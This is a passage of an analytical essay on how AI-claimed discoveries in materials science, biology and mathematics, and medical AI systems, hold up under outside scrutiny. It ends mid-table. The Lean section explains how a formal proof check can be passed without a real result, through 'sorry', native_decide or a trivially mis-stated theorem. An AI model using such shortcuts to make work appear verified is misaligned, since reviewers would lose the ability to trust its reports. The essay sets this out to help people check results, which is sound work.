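| TbSmSeO₂ | La₂SeO₂ | Two similar metals in separate positions |
| K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ | K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ | Arsenic in place of phosphorus |
| Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈ | La₂P₄S₁₄Rb₄ | Actinium and thallium in place of lanthanum and rubidium |

The last entry is also a poor candidate for use because actinium is intensely radioactive and a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. The chemists counted 18,138 compounds on the stable list that contain actinium or one of two other radioactive elements that barely occur in nature. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together they make up about 11% of the list.

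The best evidence that false ordering is widespread is the symmetry count, because it covers every entry. Giving similar atoms fixed places makes a crystal less symmetrical, just as a row of alternating red and blue beads has less symmetry than a row of identical ones. The two most common symmetry types among known crystals account for about 16% of those crystals but only about 2% of DeepMind's list. The four most common types on DeepMind's list make up 35% of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks such a centre.

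In the random sample, Cheetham and Seshadri matched all ten entries to structures already in the main database of known crystals. Matching structures can contain different elements, so chemists had not necessarily made all ten compounds before. For example, Cheetham and Seshadri matched a phosphide of copper, strontium and thulium to one of copper and calcium. Ten is also a small sample. Even if a quarter of the list, some 96,000 crystals, had no known structural match, all ten entries in a random sample would still have matches about 6% of the time. The sample shows that most of the list consists of variations on known structures, but the rest could still include many new ones.

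The chemists found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. They still called the work an exciting advance, and they were impressed that one of the ten random entries was a plausible new composition within a well-known family of alloys. Expecting usefulness from a list of predictions was a little harsh. They themselves argued that most breakthroughs come from exploring known compounds, so finding a use for a new compound may take years. The objection is fairer as a criticism of DeepMind's wording, since the paper claimed an expansion in "materials" but covered only inorganic crystals, not polymers, glasses or composites.

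DeepMind stood by all the paper's claims and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are correct, but not that the materials were new, because those scientists found them without GNoME. These materials are also a tiny share of the total. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, contrasts the millions of structures that AI has identified as stable with the several hundred that anyone had made when the predictions came out.

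### The robot laboratory and the disordered crystals

Alongside the GNoME paper, *Nature* published a paper on an attempt to make predicted compounds. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California had built the A-Lab, where software trained on the published literature chooses recipes and robots mix and heat the powders. Machine-learning models then interpret an X-ray pattern of the product. The team chose 58 targets using predictions from DeepMind and from a public database, the Materials Project, and reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

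Making a powder is one thing, but knowing what it is can be harder. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers of atoms a distance *d* apart at angles θ where

λ = 2*d* sin θ

With a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (Å) and layers 4 Å apart, the beam turns by 2θ, or about 22°. If the layers alternate between two metals, the structure repeats every 8 Å, and an extra peak appears at about 11°. If the metals share positions at random, the extra peak is missing, but the rest of the diffraction pattern looks much the same. The extra peak is faint even in an ordered crystal when the two metals scatter X-rays almost equally. An automated analysis that checks only the overall match can therefore misidentify a disordered product as the expected ordered compound.

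*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined every product the A-Lab had claimed as a success, counting 43 rather than 41. The team, from Princeton and University College London, judged that two thirds were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that chemists already knew those versions. From this and other errors in the X-ray analysis, they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

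Critics accept that the A-Lab made materials but argue that the team misidentified many of them. The ordered compounds the team reported would have been new, but the evidence that the lab had made them was poor. The disordered compounds it did make were already known. The predictions and the laboratory work both assumed ordered crystals, so the experiment could not serve as an independent check on the calculations.

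Ceder replied publicly that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better than the lab's software had, but that the aim was to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the engineering, since a machine that plans recipes and runs them day and night is useful even if it makes known compounds. But his reply does not support the claim of novelty, which made the paper sound like a discovery rather than a demonstration of equipment.

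A similar thing happened to Microsoft a year later. With its MatterGen system, described in *Nature* in January 2025, the user specifies a property, and the model gradually adjusts a random arrangement of atoms into a crystal that should have it. To show that this worked, the team asked for a crystal with a compression resistance of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in Shenzhen synthesized one of the suggested materials, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target.

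Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist, then reported in a 2025 preprint that the oxide matched a disordered compound first described in 1972, and that this compound was in MatterGen's training data. The Microsoft team had noticed that the tantalum and chromium atoms shared positions, but still presented the compound as new. The measurement is still valid, so the compound was real and came fairly close to the requested property. But if it was in the training data, it is weak evidence that the model can design new crystals. As with DM21, a fair test would need an example that was clearly absent from the training data, and even then one compound would be weak support for a general claim.

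### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had set about 950 agents to work on a database of DNA. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.

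The agents were searching for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use as laboratory tools. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) says they gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The search took about 21 hours.

One of the systems came from jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which a row of repeats holds short guide sequences. Each guide directs an enzyme to matching DNA, and scientists have adapted this to edit genes.

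The repeats almost certainly exist. Anyone can see them in the DNA sequences, and the rival who says he saw them first has in effect confirmed them. The company's scientists also found evidence that the repeats do something. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues reported in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the array produces large amounts of RNA, in separate pieces, while a phage is infecting *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

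Nobody knows what the system does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report's statement that the scientists "have not shown that the RT is active", so the enzyme at the centre of the system may not copy RNA. Anthropic was open about this gap, but its announcement also pointed out that other systems with the same features are programmable and can cut, copy or paste DNA. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the molecular machine could prove to be a new way to edit genes, though he also wrote that its usefulness, "if any", was not yet clear. The comparison with CRISPR is a good reason to do more experiments, but so far it rests on how the DNA is laid out, not on anything ART has been seen to do.

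The biologist Lucas Harrington objected in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

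The history of CRISPR partly supports Harrington. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987, but others didn't show how to use the system as a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012. Most of the work came after the first sighting, but the sighting still mattered, even though nobody could have known that then. Picking 20 candidates out of 200,000 is also real scientific work, as the magazine acknowledged, and Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, called the result "genuinely intriguing". "Discovery of an unexplained pattern" would be a fairer description than "discovery of an enzyme system", which suggests more understanding than anyone has.

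### Whether the pattern was new

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. He told the *New York Times* that he had come across these enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and that he and his colleagues had studied them for four years. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published any of this work. Recul reports that Rodríguez Mestre later told CNN the two findings were "essentially the same".

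Like Mestre, Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, thought the system was familiar. "Many of us know about these systems," he told the *Times*. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic answered that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system".

These statements can all be true. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first. Anthropic has a good claim by that standard, since no one has pointed to an earlier publication that describes the repeats in this system. But its announcement was about who first noticed the repeats, which was someone in Copenhagen if Mestre's account is right. Nobody at Anthropic could have learned this from the literature, so the mistake would be understandable, but a company that searches only published work can safely claim only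 that it has found no earlier report. Dated drafts from Mestre's team would let outsiders compare the two findings.

### Who found it

The people at Anthropic contributed more than the initial prompt and the laboratory work, which the announcement described as their only involvement. As Bot Mutiny points out, the technical report divides the project into two stages. First, the search ran without human intervention and ended with written reports for human reviewers. Then the scientists directed the analysis, and Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei's summary, that Claude "mostly, though not entirely" found the system, is closer to the report's account than the announcement is.

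Yoon and colleagues write that they themselves chose reverse transcriptases as a test case, and they knew that in bacteria these enzymes often work alongside a partner protein and RNA made from nearby DNA. Choosing a promising family of enzymes is a large part of the skill in this kind of search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such AI systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

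Claude's part in the step that Anthropic emphasised is better supported. Ordinary search software sorts DNA by features that a programmer has listed in advance, so it would miss a feature that nobody had listed. Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and remarking on the unusual repeats. One agent called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular". If the records are complete, no person pointed the agent to the repeats. That claim is narrower and easier to defend than "Claude discovered a novel enzyme system".

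Much of the interest in the story depended on how independently the AI had worked. The *Smithsonian* magazine article *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), for example, presented the work as a major advance because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own, even though nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

Mestre also worried that Claude might have been repeating his own finding. His team had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he had kept unpublished analyses and dissertation drafts in a private Claude account. He feared that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. A mathematician has made a similar complaint about OpenAI's models. Mestre, who has since stopped using Claude, says he cannot prove his suspicion and does not allege that anyone took his work deliberately. He told CNN he thought it more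 likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic denied the possibility, saying that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Outsiders cannot check either statement because they cannot see the training data or the access records.

The other evidence makes an independent finding quite plausible. Both teams had access to the DNA sequences, and the repeats are easy to see once someone looks at the right stretch. Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general, which would explain how it could flag the array without having read about it. Mestre's drafts could still have made the model more likely to pick this enzyme out of thousands. If many biologists already knew of these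 systems, as Shipman's remark suggests, Anthropic's claim to novelty is weaker, but so is the suspicion that Claude could only have learned of them from one team's chats.

Publishing the agents' full session records would let biologists see what led Claude to the array and whether it seemed to have the answer beforehand. But the records could not prove where a model got its information. To establish that, an independent auditor would have to search the training data for the Copenhagen team's drafts.

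## Expert inspection of claimed results in mathematics

A mathematical proof is easier to inspect than a crystal or a stretch of viral DNA, because everything an expert needs is on the page. However, a correct proof may be decades old, or it may be new but rely on an idea that someone else deserves credit for. Critics made both complaints about OpenAI's claims in mathematics between October 2025 and October 2026, while the results became far stronger.

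### Ten problems that other people had solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them online and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

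Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper solving the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions.

Nobody disputed the mathematics, which people had published years before. The claim was wrong only in presenting the solutions as new, and one person who knew what the list meant was enough to show this. The phrase "found solutions" is easy to misread because it can mean either looking an answer up or working it out. The search was still useful, because GPT-5 had turned up papers that the keeper of the list had missed, and OpenAI could have announced that.

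### A disproof that held up

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about two pairs per point. With a spacing of 1/5, each point has 12 such neighbours, because moving three steps across and four up also covers exactly one unit (3² + 4² = 5²), and there are about six pairs per point. Finer grids raise the number further, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, but the model found some that do.

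According to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Erdős had offered $300 for an answer and raised it to $500 in 1995. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI noted in its announcement that they also wrote a companion paper explaining it. Bloom, whose correction had embarrassed the company in October, welcomed the result and wrote that AI was helping people explore "the cathedral of mathematics". In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

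OpenAI gave mathematicians early access and published their reactions. In most fields, the company's choice of experts would be a reason for caution, but it matters less here because anyone who distrusts them can read the proof.

The inspection did turn up a fault, in attribution rather than mathematics. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature already contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. If a human had known of those results and left them out, Wood added, it would have been "professional malpractice". The comparison depends on what the model had seen in training, which is hard to establish, but either way somebody has to search for earlier work and cite it.

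### What a Lean proof certifies

Nine experts can check one proof but not hundreds. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets a computer do part of the checking. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and check it independently, so they need not rely on one piece of software.

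Lean's checking has a few loopholes. Writing "sorry" in place of a missing step makes Lean accept the step for the time being, along with everything built on it. The command native_decide hands part of the checking to the compiler, a much larger program to trust. When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, the software company noze looked for these shortcuts and reported in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that it found none in the ten main files.

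The kernel also does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one in the paper's title. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of different primes are at most 2 apart, and writes the condition in Lean as *p* − *q* ≤ 2. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 11 equals 0 instead of −8. The pair 3 and 11 therefore qualifies, as does 3 with every larger prime. Lean will correctly accept a short proof, but the theorem is trivial and has nothing to do with primes that are close together. A person therefore has to read the formal statement, but not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

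Even when the formal statement is right, a certificate does not show whether a result is new or important, or who deserves credit for it. The ten Erdős solutions that GPT-5 looked up could all, in principle, have passed Lean. A certificate also does not explain why a theorem is true. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, apologised in September 2026 for the barely readable write-up of a result on fluids that Lean had already verified.

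### Authors who can answer for a proof

By then, mathematicians had tried to settle who should get credit for work like this. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* reports that a working group of 16 researchers spent eight months on the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which came out on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reported more than 2,100 signatures.

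The declaration reserves credit for humans. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explained that the companies do not follow it, since OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Authors are usually required to be human because an author has to understand the argument, check it and answer for mistakes. A company's signature shows who is responsible for a proof but not who, if anyone, understands it. But crediting a human author can break the same norm when a model produces a correct proof from a short prompt, because the person who typed the prompt may understand the proof no better than a stranger would.

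### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure (scaled by the density), ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Solutions of much simpler equations can become infinite this way. For example, the solution of dx/dt = x² starting from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. With friction added, as in dx/dt = x² − 2x, the solution from the same starting point decays to zero. Viscosity acts as this friction in a real fluid, and for about 90 years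 nobody knew whether it always prevents the speed from becoming infinite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company's system proved that a smooth force can push a fluid at rest into a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D state that a fluid with a smooth force can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, but the result does not settle whether a fluid can break down without the force.

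OpenAI described the result on a press call before publishing the proof, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. It then released a write-up and a Lean version. The dispute that followed was over how the work had started and who deserved credit.

Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been collaborating privately on the same family of problems, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. They had proved that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster made the result public the night before OpenAI's announcement, along with a statement about OpenAI's conduct.

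| Point | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about the pair's progress | It began on 1 September after rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen, and staff linked the rumour to the pair only later |
| Human direction | Staff first told him the model had simply received the problem statement, then conceded that a team had tried several approaches | Staff set easier problems, moved agents to the promising one and passed useful ideas between groups |
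| The pair's drafts | They were in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and he got no answer about whether the model had trained on them | Nobody saw the drafts, and no specific user data was accessed, but training on de-identified data is unlikely rather than impossible |
| Announcement | OpenAI proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge | It offered a joint announcement that recognised the pair's priority |

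Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was accusing nobody. He also said he had written to an OpenAI mathematician on 3 September, two days before the agents finished, and that the mathematician had replied asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. The only contact OpenAI's post mentions is its own approach to the pair after the proof was complete. The Next Web reported that the company denies his account of how the work began.

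The published accounts largely agree on how humans directed the work. According to OpenAI, its staff chose the problems, divided the agents into groups, gave them the Euler result and used Codex to combine their best ideas. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". The agents found the proof, but anyone who heard that the model had received only the problem statement would have misunderstood how they found it.

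Whether the pair's drafts helped is harder to judge. OpenAI points out that its proofs differ from theirs and that its Euler result needs no outside force. This is good evidence that the model did not copy a finished proof, but weaker evidence that the drafts contributed nothing, since a draft can suggest a promising direction without supplying the argument. Buckmaster found the choice of a forced fluid suspicious because so few people were working on it. But versions C and D are in the official problem statement, and OpenAI says it assigned all four versions to different groups of agents, so the model had an ordinary reason to try a forced fluid. Only an independent search of the training data could do much more to resolve the question, as with the biologist's suspicion about Anthropic's enzyme discovery.

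Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had the clearest claim to credit, though they belonged to neither team. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy the two had developed in Spain. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster credited them at length in his statement. The main text of OpenAI's long announcement names Navier, Stokes and the French mathematician Jean Leray, but not Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, even though the agents could have found their strategy in ordinary publications through the stored copy of the internet they were able to read.

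### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve "major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark.

The medallists argue that, for generations, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. Solving the problem was "only a tool and proxy" for the understanding that came with it. A company that aims directly at solutions can produce them without that understanding, and then the number of famous problems solved no longer measures it. The medallists add that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or cite earlier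 work. They also fear for students, who learn by working on problems.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) makes a practical version of the argument. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for work that a quick solution leaves for later. Henry Cohn argues that people without the relevant understanding cannot work out which questions they need answered, so a service that supplies only answers would be less useful than it sounds.

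More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign it. He has early access to some OpenAI models, but the company has never paid him. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But some mathematicians, including Gowers, want above all to solve problems and see understanding as the means of doing so, and the letter implies that this attitude is wrong.

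*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and that machine-made proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but noted that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. Doğan thought it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing them.

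Doğan is right about universities, but this does not answer the medallists' main point. If a solved problem is no longer good evidence of new understanding, a company that presents a list of solved problems as progress in mathematics needs other evidence of that progress. The list is still excellent evidence of what the model can do, which the medallists never denied.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

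On 21 September OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave no details, so for two weeks outsiders could not check the claim. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group of nine. Its members include Gowers, Wood and Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members can speak freely in public, except about confidential matters.

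After receiving more than 600 replies from mathematicians, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. For companies that continued, it recommended releasing significant results as soon as possible and explained how to do so.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped around 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the collection within days for *On mass-produced math* (2026), and their figures can be roughly compared with what AGMAI had asked for.

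| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Both for only ten results |
| A Lean version where possible | Complete for 42% |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempted |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository |

About 45% of papers had Lean code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Leech and colleagues warned on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. As in the prime-number example, somebody still has to read the statements in these papers.

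The most useful figure OpenAI supplied is the total of 4,000 problems tried, because without it readers would have seen only the successes. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or roughly 6% of the total. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive", while noting that an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, far less than Navier–Stokes did.

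OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after their release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is only a minimum, since a day is very little time to inspect so many papers. Lean catches sign errors in proofs, so the papers without a Lean version deserve the closest reading.

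The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release as a whole in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), calling it "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with the company. It accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise. The accusation is fair with respect to AGMAI's request to stop, but AGMAI had also asked companies to publish the results they already had, and OpenAI did. The statement refers to manuscripts "purporting" to contain solutions but does not identify a mistake in any of them.

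OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, three results announced on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described such manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. OpenAI thereby conceded much of what the medallists had argued. The mathematical result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. It also settles, in all dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The second result disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems cannot be solved much faster than by brute force. The third concerns the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

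OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and advise on how to release each result. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of interviews by The Verge, researchers called the findings major but resented that the company chose who would oversee the checking. Following the shepherds' advice, OpenAI let anyone read the mathematical proof but held back the physics result until an expert group had decided how to publish it.

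## Testing medical AI on new patients

A medical AI system that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients, equipment and record-keeping. External validation can reveal such failures and does not require the company's code.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want the earliest possible warning. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, offers a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's sepsis risk from the hospital record. The original version was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that performed as well as Google's aftershock network. Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and gave its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83.

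In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were using to predict sepsis. On 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, its AUC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

They also checked what would happen if staff received an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6. The model would have flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. The table converts their counts to rates.

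| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 66 |
| Stays flagged | 181 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 22 |
| Sepsis cases not flagged | 44 |
| False alarms | 159 |
| Sepsis cases flagged that doctors had not treated in time | 5 |

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only about one flagged patient in 38 had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly. This is the most damaging result, because an alert is of little use if the patient is already getting antibiotics.

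Epic told reporters that the researchers had studied a hypothetical setup and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss even more sepsis cases. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

The gap between the two AUCs probably has more to do with how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author accepted that Epic had not made a mistake in its analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. Hospitals assign these codes after doctors diagnose a patient, so a model trained to predict them may partly be learning what doctors already suspect. Epic's figure could therefore be correct and still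 be an overclaim if a hospital took it as a measure of early warning.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version, which range from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic had said. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a good warning.

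Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own data. Both changes address problems that outsiders had found. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reported AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version is much better at ranking patients, but the study found that it still produced many alerts and that a low share of them were correct. The study advises each hospital to test the model locally, which makes sense because the model differs slightly between hospitals.

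### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment helps if doctors find the damage early. In Thailand, nurses screen people with diabetes by photographing their retinas. Before clinics used Google's system, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an eye specialist, who might take weeks to reply. Google's deep-learning system could grade a good photograph about as well as a specialist and was supposed to give the result while the patient was still in the clinic.

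For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. These critics were Google's own researchers and their Thai partners, and Google itself publicised their findings.

The system rejected about 21% of the 1,838 photographs it received in its first six months. Its designers had made it reject unclear images because a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their sight. But a clear photograph requires the pupil to widen in the dark, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The nurses were also working quickly, with many people waiting.

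The rejection rate per photograph can understate the share of patients affected. Suppose each patient has one photograph of each eye and needs both accepted. If the rejections were independent, 1 − 0.79² = 38% of patients would have at least one photograph rejected. Poor light usually spoils both photographs, so the real share would probably be lower, but it could not be below the per-photograph rate of 21%.

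Under the project's rules, patients whose photographs were rejected were referred to a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long trip and a day without pay. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph. Some retook photographs repeatedly, and some discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared sending them on a pointless trip. Slow internet connections delayed the uploads, so patients who had been promised a quick result had to wait.

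These findings are consistent with the accuracy Google had reported, which described photographs good enough to grade. A company can report such a figure truthfully even when its system gives no answer for a fifth of the photographs taken in real clinics. A laboratory test would have revealed the problem only if it included the bad photographs and counted each rejection as a failure.

Before the system arrived, nurses varied in their ability to read the photographs, according to passages of the study by Beede and colleagues that are reproduced online. Even an imperfect system can improve on uneven skill and a long wait.

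A larger, later study in Thailand gave better results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients who received the system's answer on the spot, while a retina specialist checked every photograph for safety. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. It caught 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and had about the same rate of false alarms. 31.5% of patients got a referral, including those with poor vision or photographs the system could not grade.

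The system therefore worked on new patients, at least with specialists supporting it. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, points out that important questions remained open, including whether getting an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend their hospital appointments. Attendance matters more to their eyesight than a few percentage points of accuracy.

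### Google's breast screening in the NHS

The dispute over Google's 2020 breast-screening paper was about whether outsiders could check it. On 10 March 2026, two linked papers in *Nature Cancer* provided much more evidence about the system itself. Google worked with the NHS and Imperial College London to test the system on new patients, so the research was not wholly independent.

The main study retrospectively compared the AI's reading of 115,973 mammograms with the first radiologist's. The mammograms were taken at five NHS screening services in 2015 and 2016. As in 2020, the team used 39 months of follow-up to find out which women had cancer. According to the abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the AI caught 54.1% of the cancers and the radiologists 43.7%. Both figures look low partly because of the long follow-up. The results in the table are calculated from the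 published rates. About 17 women in every 1,000 had cancer.

| Per 1,000 women screened | First radiologist | Google's AI |
|---|---|---|
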